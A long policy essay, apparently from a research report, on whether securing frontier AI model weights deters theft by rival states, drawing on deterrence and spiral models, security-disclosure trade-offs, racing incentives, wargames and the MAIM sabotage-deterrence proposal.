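A lab could also publish its security level on RAND's scale, which would not reveal which alarms it uses. Gekker and colleagues want standards to specify what levels 3 to 5 require and how a lab would prove that it had reached them. Their participants ranked auditing protocols seventh for importance, and specifications for the most demanding break-in tests second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues also want measurable requirements, such as how quickly a lab must detect an intruder. These would help auditors, but intruders would also learn from a published time limit how long they might have.

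A published security level deters only the attackers it would keep out. Certification at level 3 may discourage criminals, but it also confirms to Chinese or Russian intelligence that their hackers would probably get in. Anthropic's May 2025 statement about the limits of its new protections was similar. This honesty helps customers and regulators but gives a state no reason to hold back. Publishing a level would help deter the most capable states only once labs reached level 4 or 5, which could take several years.

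Test results could show how strong a defence is without revealing how it works. A lab might announce that a skilled outside team had tried to steal its weights and failed. But a handful of failed attempts would be weaker evidence than it sounds. For the rival in the example to be 95 per cent confident that its chance of success was below 0.2, the team would have to fail 14 times in a row, assuming that the attempts were independent and the team was as capable as the rival. For a chance below 0.05, it would have to fail 59 times. Few labs could run that many serious attempts, and a state might still believe that its own hackers were better.

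Anthropic came close to this approach in its October 2026 announcement about distillation. It published the size of the reduction and described its measures in general terms, without saying how its system recognises an extraction attempt. Distillers can check the claim against what they manage to collect, so it is much more believable than a statement about defences they have never tested.

Holmes recommends something similar for weapons. A navy can show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding the technical details of the missile. This is sometimes called selective disclosure, and Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines cases including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. But observers may be impressed by the wrong things. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with missiles and guns crowded on deck, looked more powerful than better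 American ships that kept their missiles inside the hull. A lab might similarly impress foreign visitors with fences and guards while its most important protections are in software they cannot see.

### Deception

The American stealth aircraft programme combined disclosure with deception. In the early 1980s, French intelligence obtained the Farewell Dossier, documents that revealed most of the KGB's efforts to acquire Western technology. The United States allegedly used it to work out what Soviet spies were looking for and feed them false information. According to Green and Long, the aim was to let Moscow know that stealth worked while misleading it about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth, which suggests that the deception protected the technology. This does not show that stealth made Soviet leaders more cautious, and Green and Long say only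 that it may have strengthened deterrence.

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue that hackers' reliance on deception to get in and stay hidden leaves them open to deception in turn. A defender can set up false servers, plant false documents and watch what the intruders do. Attackers who suspect this have to move more slowly and check whatever they steal.

In the cost-benefit formula, decoys make an attempt more expensive and reduce its expected value. The size of that reduction depends on how easily the thief can test what it has stolen. A state with enough chips can run stolen weights and soon find out whether they are any good. A false training method is harder to expose, because the thief may have to do a large training run to discover that it doesn't work. Deception may therefore be more useful for research secrets, which are harder than weights to protect in other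 ways.

Deception deters only if the rival suspects it. A lab could announce that it uses decoys without saying where, but a lab with no decoys could say the same, so the rival would need some proof, such as a publicised case in which a foreign service acted on false files. A company that wants foreign governments to trust its published audit results also cannot easily spread false information about its security, and it may not lawfully mislead its investors. Planting false files for intruders to find would cause fewer problems, since nobody has a right to rely on stolen documents.

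### Making the threat of punishment public

Some threats of punishment also have to stay hidden. If Washington planned to retaliate by disrupting a rival's computer networks, showing how would help the rival fix the weakness. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) model a defender that can signal its ability to retaliate but cannot be sure who attacked it. In some outcomes of their game, an imprecise signal deters the attacker and leaves the defender better off. In another, the defender benefits from a signal that leads the attacker to attack more often, so a state cannot assume that hinting at its strength will always reduce attacks.

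Economic sanctions are easier to threaten openly, because a company usually cannot escape them just by knowing they are coming. The government could therefore publicise the penalties for theft while labs kept the more fragile parts of their defences secret. It would still have to name the thief, and proving the accusation in public might require it to reveal how it found out, as the Reagan administration did with its intercepts in 1983. Washington could more easily give up a source it could replace, so it may find it easier to name the people behind a clumsy theft than those behind a sophisticated one.

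Officials who make deterrent threats may also not know how well the labs are defended. Green and Long describe war games in which participants must take secret weapons on trust. One designer called these weapons "magic pixie dust". If only a few people at a lab and one intelligence agency knew about its defences, the Treasury and the White House might promise too much or too little when deciding how to respond to a theft.

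### Advertising what is worth stealing

A public threat also draws attention to what it protects. Gekker and colleagues are wary of labelling AI assets as strategic because the label could signal that the assets are vulnerable as well as valuable. They see this as a form of the security dilemma that deterrence policies in other fields have faced. They advise the government to show resolve without exposing weakness.

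In the invented example, suppose a declaration persuades the rival that the model is worth 250 instead of 100. An attempt still costs 20, so the rival now attacks whenever it expects to succeed more than 8 per cent of the time. It would therefore attack the hardened lab that disclosed a little about its defences and gave it a 15 per cent chance of success. If the rival cannot tell the labs apart, more than 93 per cent of them would have to be hardened to deter it.

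The warning probably applies more to vulnerability than to value. Rival governments can already see what investors pay for AI companies and how far Washington has gone to restrict chip exports, so Beijing would learn little from another statement that AI is important. It would learn much more from a list of the models, companies or data centres that the government considered critical, especially if the list included the reasons they needed protection.

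The government could avoid publishing such a list by describing the conduct it would punish. A promise to sanction anyone who steals a model from an American company would cover every lab without identifying any as especially valuable or weak. Officials could keep the list of critical assets in the classified strategy that Gekker and colleagues propose alongside the public declaration. Labs could then disclose more about their own security as they improved it, starting with the defences that would still work if attackers knew about them.

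## Would fewer thefts make the competition steadier?

If better security led foreign intelligence services to largely give up trying to steal American AI models, the rivalry between the United States and China could become calmer, because American labs would have a secure lead and less need to hurry. It could instead become more dangerous, because China would have lost a way to catch up and a way to see what the labs were doing. The deterrence argument assumes the calmer outcome, but that assumption could be false even if the argument's other premises were true.

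### What a secure lead buys

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case that preventing theft would make the competition steadier. He imagines a theft when an American lab has a model that can do AI research by itself. A rival that stole the weights could use copies of the model to develop its successor, erasing the American lead even if the rival had been years behind. He thinks a few months' lead in superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) could decide a war, so the thief would have a strong reason to skip safety precautions and the United States would have to hurry too.

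He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin. A lab could take an extra six months for safety research during very fast progress, and a government could use its AI to build defences against new weapons the technology had made possible. A lead of one or two months would leave no time for either. A lab that reached this point with weak security would have to either press ahead and in effect hand the model to China, or wait until it had improved its security and risk losing its lead.

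Security also matters to anyone who wants limits on AI development. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss such limits in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), using a simple model from fellow philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. The developer has to be able to stop when tests show that the next system would fall outside this range, because otherwise the tests are worth much less.

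But a developer that stops using a model it judges too dangerous cannot make a thief stop using a stolen copy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that nobody can recall stolen weights, and recommends that a government project plan for crisis diplomacy with whoever holds them. Similarly, a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not stop North Korea from using a model it had stolen. Preventing theft of the weights is therefore close to a precondition for any limit on using an existing model. It matters less for a limit on building a new one, since nobody can steal a model that hasn't been trained, although stolen research might help a third country train it.

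It is less clear how long a lead tighter security would give American labs. Aschenbrenner expected them to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but Chinese labs have trailed by only about seven months on average. Distillation may account for some of the difference. The rest would have to come from China's own research and from what the labs publish, and tighter security would not stop either.

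Security also slows a lab's own research, which shortens the lead it protects. *implications of the ai security gap*, a post on an online forum, argues that safety research might slow the most. Aschenbrenner answers a similar objection by saying that the country is better off with 90 per cent of its research speed than losing its whole lead to leaks. At that rate, two years of strict security would set a lab back about 2.4 months, leaving 4.6 months of a seven-month lead if China's pace did not change. If security slowed research by a quarter, only one month would be left.

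*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to think about how long better security would delay a rival. The paper studies whether developers should release their models openly, and treats theft, distillation, independent research and foreign releases as separate routes to the same capability. Each route has a rate, and the rates add up. In Commey's baseline, which he chose for illustration, a sophisticated adversary has a combined rate of 0.95 a year and needs about 12.6 months on average to get an adequate substitute. If theft accounted for 0.25 of the 0.95, closing that route would raise the average to about 17 months. If theft accounted for 0.05, closing it would add only about three weeks.

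The model assumes that the developer does not change its own pace in response, so it cannot show whether the extra months would make anyone less hurried. Another RAND study, Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), finds that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so measures that make it more expensive to acquire delay its spread only for a limited time. Sytsma recommends using that time to develop safeguards and defences.

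### A lead worth racing for

A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. The Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises the possibility that the leader would race instead. In a hypothetical case, an American lab is 12 months ahead, and a thief who copied its model would be one month behind. With a 50 per cent chance of theft, the lab's expected lead is 6.5 months. If better security cuts that chance to 5 per cent, the expected lead rises to about 11.5 months.

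Hardening also raises the lab's reward for hurrying. Before hardening, an extra month of lead was worth half a month on average, because half the time a thief would wipe it out. Afterwards it is worth 0.95 of a month. Suppose that skipping some safety tests would gain the lab four months, and that it considers the added risk as bad as losing three. It would run the tests before hardening, when the gain is worth two months, and skip them afterwards, when the gain is worth 3.8.

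In the example, every month of lead has equal value. A lab that already felt safely ahead might care much less about a thirteenth month of lead than about a second, and in that case hardening its security would make it more patient. Aschenbrenner's case depends on leaders thinking this way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how theft affects the decision to race in the first place. They imagine two states that each choose whether to race towards AGI, and adjust the payoffs as they add considerations. The payoffs only rank the outcomes.

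| Consideration added | Neither races | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 each | Racer 4, other 0 | 2 each |
| Racing makes catastrophes more likely | 3 each | Racer 4, other 0 | 1 each |
| A decisive lead is hard to get | 3 each | Racer 3, other 0 | 1 each |
| The states can cooperate and deter each other | 5 each | Racer 3, other 0 | 1 each |

In the usual argument for racing, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. When all the considerations are included, a state gains nothing by racing if the other holds back, but it should still race if it expects the other to race.

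Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive lead is hard to get, partly because weak security lets a state that falls behind steal its rival's model. They also cite sabotage and the likelihood that AI will improve gradually. Reliable security would therefore weaken their case against racing. If it raised the payoff for racing alone back to 4, racing would again be the best choice for both states, unless they also believed that cooperation was achievable and worth more than winning.

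### Theft in wargames and scenarios

Nobody appears to have run the same exercise with and without theft and compared the results. The closest evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. The teams take public and secret actions as they compete to develop AI that would transform society. Dice decide uncertain outcomes, including whether the finished system is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from running 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

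Theft of weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. It mattered most when one bloc led in AI research and the other in hacking, which happened surprisingly often late in the game. A theft on the final turn changed the race immediately and often destabilised it. In some games the blocs then attacked each other, in some they negotiated, and in others nobody reacted and both sides deployed their systems. Governments that negotiated under time pressure usually failed to find an arrangement that satisfied both, which fits the claim that a short margin leaves little time for bargaining.

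The games give less support to the idea that leaders use spare time for testing. No team delayed deployment because of safety worries, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. But several teams often finished together, so few had a comfortable lead to use for testing.

In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In one typical move, China and Tencent ran a joint operation to halt Alphabet's research or, failing that, to be able to steal the result. If theft and sabotage are alternatives for a losing side, blocking theft could make sabotage more likely.

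These are the impressions of the people who ran the games, and the rules encouraged theft, because the success of a team's secret research often depended on who was better at hacking. Written scenarios are even weaker evidence. Their writers choose what happens, so they can illustrate Aschenbrenner's argument but cannot test it. In AI 2027, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, a foreign power obtains the weights of a model called Agent-2. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the sprint that follows, in which the two sides copy and scale up the model instead of inventing new safeguards.

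### A rival that can neither steal nor see

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what other governments might do if they feared that AI would let the United States dominate them. At worst, they might start a preventive war. They might also develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up. Their fear would depend on whether they believed that AI could give one state such dominance, that the United States was on track to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten their survival. They would be easier to reassure if they doubted any of these, or if they thought American dominance would last only until they caught up.

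Better security makes a rival less confident that it can catch up, since theft is one of the quickest ways to do so. Its effect on whether the rival thinks the United States is on track to build AGI is harder to predict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that there may be little risk of war if American secrecy leaves China unable to tell that the United States is building AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry instead that a state could wrongly conclude, perhaps because its opponent has started hiding its work, that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet, and fire missiles at it.

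The race for the atomic bomb shows how secrecy can hold a rival back but also make a race more hurried. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. German scientists made a faulty measurement the following year and rejected graphite. With no published result to correct them, they turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed their project. But the Allies knew little about the German project. They hurried to beat a German bomb that was never close, and learned only late in the war how far behind Germany was.

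A rival government may find a lab's secrecy just as alarming when the lab is privately owned. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way could see a company's silence about its best model as state secrecy.

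Washington could try to offset such fears by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest examine several ways to do this, such as building respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern how models behave. They think it would be hard to convince a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. Such rules would also reassure only governments that had some way to check them, and keeping spies out of labs removes one way to check.

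### Threatening to disable each other's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime in which the labs' vulnerability to sabotage would deter states from trying to dominate one another through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made the attempt could expect the others to sabotage its project before it succeeded. They would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically only as a last resort.

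The regime depends on states being able to see and reach each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortifying data centres and compare leaving them exposed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. They do want labs to secure their weights against rogue actors such as terrorists, a standard closer to level 3 than to level 5 on RAND's scale.

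MAIM directly challenges the idea that hardening steadies competition, as well as Mueller's view, in Kreps and colleagues, that protecting AI from attack would hardly alarm a rival. Under MAIM, a rival relies on sabotage to avoid being dominated, so it would have good reason to fear losing that option.

Whether MAIM would work is doubtful, mainly because states might not know when to act. Arnold gives four reasons in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

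- Chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials partly because its gains came from better algorithms.
- Progress may come in bursts that are over before an intelligence service understands them.
- Many labs work on frontier AI, often at several sites each.
- Spying raises tensions, and an agent who can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it.

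Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and provoke an American attack, or Washington might miss a new design that gave China a decisive lead. Each government would also know that the other might strike on weak evidence, which would give both a reason to strike first.

Arnold adds that China can probably spy more easily, because Western labs are poorly protected and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. His plan for military-grade security would remove this advantage. That might suit the United States, but each side would then have to monitor the other largely through its chip purchases and construction sites, which is the evidence Arnold trusts least.

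*Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress, and therefore whether the threat of sabotage is believable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage through hacking, including in wartime. They argue that if labs became much harder to hack, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, a situation they call "dangerously unstable".

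They do not reject deterrence altogether, because it might buy time, and they cannot say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend MAIM against its critics by arguing that no state could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises to use it peacefully. If they are right, openness about capabilities reassures a rival only while the leader is some way from dominance. Near that point, openness could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

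### Guarding weights without hiding capabilities

The two sides often use the word "secrecy" for different things. A lab can prevent anyone from copying its weights and still tell the world what its models can do. It could also hide a model's existence and store the weights carelessly. The arguments about stability depend on different combinations:

| Argument | What rivals must be unable to copy | What rivals must be able to see |
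|---|---|---|
| A secure lead leaves time for safety | Weights and research secrets | Nothing |
| A secure lead is more worth racing for | Weights and research secrets | Nothing |
| A rival left in the dark assumes the worst | Nothing | How capable the models are and how fast they are improving |
| The threat of sabotage prevents a bid for dominance | Weights, if the thief is a rogue actor | Progress, and where it is happening |

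Protecting a lead therefore doesn't require hiding capabilities, so labs could prevent theft without leaving rivals unsure of what their models can do. For example, a limit on how much data can leave a data centre protects the weights without concealing what the model does. It also wouldn't stop an intruder from corrupting a training run, so it could coexist with MAIM. By contrast, a completely isolated network with closely vetted staff would keep out thieves, saboteurs and observers.

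Research secrets are harder than weights to protect without also hiding a lab's capabilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a separate problem from weights, and some of the measures it discusses affect remote work, travel and communication. A rival learns much about a lab's progress from researchers who talk, publish and change jobs, so these measures would hide that progress from the rival as well as slow it down. The paper leaves each organisation to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the drawbacks of protecting it. One drawback would be the alarm that secrecy causes abroad, which a company has little reason to consider.

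Selling access to a model lets a rival government see what the model can do, but not whether it is the lab's best. Access also lets rivals copy the model's abilities through distillation. In April 2026, a House committee unanimously backed a bill against such copying, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Tighter controls on access would protect the lead but also make it harder for rivals to judge its size.

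Outside checks might reveal what an AI system can do without revealing how it works. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes proposals for managing AI that does its own research. They include making automated research more transparent, developing technology to verify what other states are doing, and lengthening the American lead to gain time. If such checks work, a longer lead is plausibly compatible with the other two aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that running them without exposing sensitive information is still a research problem.

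Who enforces security also affects how foreign governments see it. A separate RAND report describes several ways to enforce it. The government could enforce standards for developers of high-risk models, or authorise companies whose models federal agencies use. An industry group could certify its own members, or companies could regulate themselves with government help. A foreign government would probably find it easier to believe that a lab was still a private company if it were certified than if soldiers guarded its building. However, a lab would probably still need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

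Timing may matter as much as the choice of measures. Aschenbrenner wants labs to start tightening security now and do it gradually, because a crash programme just before superintelligence would slow research far more. A crash programme would also alarm a rival far more. If American labs went silent over a few weeks, just as their models were improving fastest, Beijing could reasonably conclude that something decisive was about to happen. It could infer much less from the same measures if labs introduced them over several years, while the models were less powerful.

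## When the deterrence model fits a rival state better than the spiral model

The same security measures at American labs could alarm one rival government and merely annoy another. Jervis called the other side's intention "a major determinant" of what a threat achieves, according to notes on his 1976 book that students at an American air force school share on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki. He also advised people who argue about policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary they would count as evidence. Otherwise they can attribute any theft to fear if they believe in the spiral model, or to greed if they believe in the deterrence model.

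Michaels (2022), in *Deterrence and War Initiation Decisions*, argues that much discussion of deterrence concentrates on military strength and neglects why states decide to fight, and warns that the resulting policies can set off an arms race or a spiral. Plans to protect AI labs from "state actors" similarly neglect why each state would steal a model. China, Russia and North Korea might all steal one if they could, but they want different things and would respond differently to stronger security.

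### Van Evera's four questions

Van Evera's notes on MIT OpenCourseWare end with four questions for choosing between threats and inducements. Is the other state an aggressor, and does it know it? Are its claims legitimate, and does it think they are? How strong is it? Would getting what it wants make it more powerful?

Van Evera describes an aggressor as a state with large aims beyond the ones it declares. Such a state usually knows this, assumes that others know it too, and takes any concession as weakness. It is mostly probing whether anyone has guessed its real aims, so threats are safer than conciliation. But some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors. His example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, which in his account forgot its acts of aggression as soon as it committed them. A state like that would probably take a firm response as an unprovoked attack, so conciliation may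 be safer.

Chinese leaders could hardly think themselves innocent if they ordered hackers to copy a lab's weights for a Chinese company, because Xi promised in 2015 not to steal for commercial advantage. They could more easily think themselves innocent if the weights were for the army, since the Chinese and American governments both treat military spying as normal. Beijing's openly stated aim of taking Taiwan also doesn't settle whether the deterrence model fits China, because people who disagree about China mostly disagree about what else it wants.

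The legitimacy of a claim affects how much a state learns from getting its way. If Washington gives in to a claim that both sides think is fair, the rival learns little about what else it could get, whereas giving in to one that both know is unfair sets a much wider precedent. But a rival that sincerely believes it is in the right will feel wronged by a refusal, and Van Evera thinks standing firm may then be more dangerous than giving in.

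By this test, Washington should respond differently to different ways of stealing from a lab. Chinese regulators defended distillation in July 2026 as a standard technique, and developers in many countries use it. If Washington tolerated it, Beijing might conclude only that Americans partly accept the practice. Heavy punishment could look like another attempt, alongside the chip controls, to hold back Chinese industry. The false accounts are harder to defend than distillation itself, so punishing the fraud would cause less genuine resentment. Nobody claims a right to copy weights from another company's servers, so tolerating that would set the widest precedent.

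A strong state is more likely than a weak one to think that others gave way because they feared it, so Van Evera considers strong states more dangerous to appease. China could easily attribute American leniency over a theft to its own control of critical minerals. North Korea has far less to threaten the American economy with, and would have more reason to think that Washington had not noticed or had other priorities. The same unpunished theft would probably embolden Beijing more than Pyongyang, but punishing Beijing would also do the United States the most harm.

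Van Evera's last question is whether gains are cumulative, meaning that each one makes the next easier. If they are, the rival's "appetite will grow with the eating". Germany's gain at Munich was cumulative. The Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, and German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands less than six months later.

Stolen weights are at least as clear a case, because a thief can use a strong model to find software flaws that would let them break into another lab, or to write and test code for a successor model. Chinese-linked hackers are already suspected of using an AI tool against American government agencies, so a stolen model might go straight to people who know how to automate a break-in. Research secrets may stay useful longer, since weights can be out of date within months.

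Cumulative gains also make it doubtful that a state which mainly wants safety will stop once it feels safe. Van Evera argues that new strength can change a state's aims, because the state can now take things that used to be out of reach. A government that stole a model only to keep up might end up ahead in cyber operations and start looking for ways to use that advantage. This is a reason to guard weights whatever the rival intends now, provided it has the chips to run what it steals.

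### How well China fits the deterrence model

Van Evera's answers can differ between disputes. The deterrence model, as Glaser defines it, makes five assumptions about the rival and its view of the defender, and China fits some much better than others.

One assumption of the deterrence model is that the rival is highly expansionist. In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Glaser judges that America's principal rivals are probably both greedy and insecure. He suggests that Russia may have invaded Ukraine both because it believed that Ukraine should be Russian and because it felt threatened by NATO's expansion. China wants Taiwan, although its officials describe unification as a matter of national security. The assumption is therefore partly true, more clearly for Russia than for China.

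The deterrence model also assumes that the two sides share few interests. China and the United States both stand to lose from a catastrophic AI accident, and neither wants terrorists to get a powerful AI model. They also trade heavily. But Jervis points out that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War, so shared interests do not guarantee restraint.

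The assumption that the rival knows the defender has no aggressive plans is the least plausible of the five. When President Obama moved more American forces to East Asia, China thought the United States already had enough there for its stated purposes and took the increase as a sign of hostility. Dean Acheson made the same assumption about the Soviet Union when he asked the Senate to approve the NATO treaty in 1949. He said that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally agreed, comparing the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Jervis uses their exchange to show that a government that takes its own innocence for granted will treat any objection as evidence that the objector has aggressive plans.

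Some historical evidence supports the assumption that rivals take concessions as a sign of weakness. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter that Western concessions would bring further demands, as Jervis notes in his 2001 article on the Cold War. Nobody has published comparable testimony from Beijing about AI.

The last assumption is that credibility in one dispute carries over to others. Statistics on military disputes mostly count against this, since yielding did much more harm on the same kind of issue than on other issues.

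If these judgements are right, the deterrence model as a whole describes China badly, and anyone who reasons directly from Munich to AI theft is assuming too much. The case for securing model weights still holds, because it depends mainly on whether rivals have the opportunity to steal them. It is also hard to say how badly the model must fit before it should be rejected. Jervis complained in *Deterrence Theory Revisited* that the theory's limits were unclear and that it did not explain how a state could change its adversary's motives.

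### States that are both greedy and afraid

The deterrence model also assumes that the rival feels secure. Glaser treats greed and insecurity as separate traits, so a state can be greedy, insecure, both or neither. He avoids the word "expansionist" because an insecure state may also want territory.

| | Feels safe | Feels threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Not greedy | Little reason to steal a model beyond routine spying | Steals to keep up, and pressure makes it more hostile (the spiral model) |
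| Greedy | Steals when theft is cheap, and concessions encourage it (the deterrence model) | Steals for gain and from fear, and either pressure or concessions can make it worse |

These types differ by degree, and a government could move from one to another after a change of leader or a few good years. Neither standard model covers the bottom right corner, where Glaser puts Russia and China.

A state that is both greedy and frightened is hard to deter because its fear makes threats less effective. Insecure states are less willing to compromise, take more confrontational positions in crises and have more reason to start a preventive war. A policy that raises the penalty for aggression can therefore also make the rival more willing to accept it. Restraint is also risky, since any sign of weakness may tempt the same government to act on its greed.

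Glaser's example is NATO's treatment of Ukraine. In 2008 the alliance promised that Ukraine would eventually become a member, then left it outside. He thinks the slow process may have been the worst of both worlds, because it made Russia feel insecure without doing enough to deter an invasion. Something similar could happen with AI labs if Washington declared them vital to national power, talked about the military advantage they will bring, and then took five years or more to protect them against the most capable spies. A greedy and frightened rival would then have new reasons to steal and nearly the same chance of success as before.

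Glaser argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that concessions are always a mistake with a greedy state that feels safe, but may help with a greedy state that is afraid. Reducing its fear could do more good than the lost military strength does harm, depending on the case. Randall Schweller, another political scientist, disagrees. He holds that there is no security dilemma at all when one of the states is greedy. If he is right and Beijing is greedy, American efforts to reassure it would be wasted.

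Some states also have fears that nobody can relieve. Jervis thought that Stalin would have felt safe only if the United States had withdrawn completely from Western Europe and much of the continent had submitted to Soviet influence. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Conciliating such a state is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive.

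Jervis concluded that the security dilemma had not been the main cause of the Cold War, which surprised readers who associated him with the idea. One of them, the historian Francis Gavin, recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* asking him, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" Jervis did find elements of a security dilemma, especially in the arms competition after the mid-1960s. Fear of falling behind then drove both governments, and both could have accepted rough equality sooner.

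The spiral model's advice to reassure a frightened rival is correct only if American conduct could reduce the rival's fear. The Chinese Communist Party, like the Soviet leadership, has domestic reasons to warn its people about foreign threats. But China has also gained enormously from trade and contact with the West, whereas Stalin tried to prevent such contact, so China is a better candidate for reassurance than Stalin's Soviet Union was.

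### Judging motives from theft

Frightened and greedy states both have reason to steal a frontier model, so theft alone, including the distillation that American agencies described in September 2026, does not show which kind a rival is.

Whether a state's motives look defensive or offensive can depend on how far the analyst traces its reasoning. The Soviet Union at first seemed to have put missiles in Cuba to protect itself and its ally, as the security dilemma would suggest. Later research indicated that Khrushchev also wanted them to pressure the West over Berlin, which makes his motives look offensive. But Jervis finds that Khrushchev cared about Berlin mainly because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks defensive again. Theft from an AI lab could have similarly layered motives. China might steal a model to avoid falling behind,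 want to keep up so that it can take Taiwan, and want Taiwan to preserve what it considers its own territorial integrity.

Changes in a state's behaviour are better evidence of its motives than the behaviour itself. If Washington relaxed some chip controls, or agreed to limits on military AI that China could check, a state that stole out of fear should steal less, or at least care less about the most dangerous systems. A greedy state would keep stealing, and might do more with the extra chips. This test is imperfect because the effect could take years to appear and Washington would be taking a risk to find out.

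Another test is how a rival responds to a modest penalty. Jervis notes that Stalin held back, as he did in Greece, mainly when he expected the West to resist strongly. If small but reliable sanctions ended most theft, the thieves would seem to have been opportunists, since a state that believed its survival was at stake would presumably keep stealing. American officials saw roughly this pattern after 2014, when commercial hacking fell and military spying did not. Continued theft would be weaker evidence of a state's motives, because a greedy state might also keep stealing if it valued the models more than it feared the sanctions.

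Other evidence would help too:

- A state that stole only to keep up should lose interest once it had caught up.
- A frightened state should want to know what American models can do, and may welcome inspections that would tell it. A government that turned down a fair offer of mutual inspection, and continued to take weights, would look less frightened.
- A frightened state should use what it steals mostly to protect itself. Selling a stolen model to other governments, or using it to extort money or territory, would point to greed.

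A rival may also steal out of contempt. In his notes on types of spiral, hosted on MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera describes governments that bully others because they think them cowards. He treats this as a case where the deterrence and spiral models overlap, since earlier appeasement can cause the contempt. Such a spiral tends to be slow, or never starts, because a firm response shows the bully that it was wrong. If Beijing has been stealing because it thinks Washington timid, one well-chosen penalty might change its behaviour more than years of argument about American resolve.

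The argument so far treats China as a single actor. Glaser argues that a defender's policy can work by changing the balance of power inside the rival government, without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose some Chinese officials favour large-scale theft and others prefer to invest in domestic research or avoid a quarrel. An easy success would help the first group win money and promotions, while a run of failures would help their opponents. Weak security at labs could therefore encourage more theft even if no official in Beijing had ever doubted American resolve. A defender's policy could also backfire, since an insulting public accusation might embarrass the cautious officials and strengthen the others.

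Jervis warned in 1988 that even historians with full access to the archives may not be able to settle questions about intentions. Officials in Washington have far less evidence, and they have to choose how to protect the labs without knowing which type of rival they face.

### Whether a guarded lab looks threatening

That uncertainty matters less if the measures don't frighten other states. In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the security dilemma nearly disappears when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's land, and forts, fixed guns and warning systems come close to this. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction hopeless, because a weapon looks offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are facing. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered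 that even if the line is blurred, many cases fall clearly on one side or the other.

A limit on how much data can leave a building is clearly defensive, since it can't be used to break into a Chinese lab or repositioned for an attack. Jervis classed the hardening of missile sites as purely defensive because it doesn't make a first strike any easier. By the same test, guarding model weights against copying is defensive. In this respect, it threatens a rival less than almost any weapon would.

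Jervis recognized that defenses can also serve an aggressor. Both criminals and policemen wear bulletproof vests, and both Hitler and the French built lines of forts. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany's forts were finished and France could no longer enter the country, the states of central Europe would think very differently about their foreign policies. The forts were defensive, but they left Germany freer to act elsewhere. A rival could see a well-guarded lab the same way if it expected the model inside to be dangerous. It would then fear the model itself, and leaving the weights easy to steal would be a poor way for Americans to relieve that fear.

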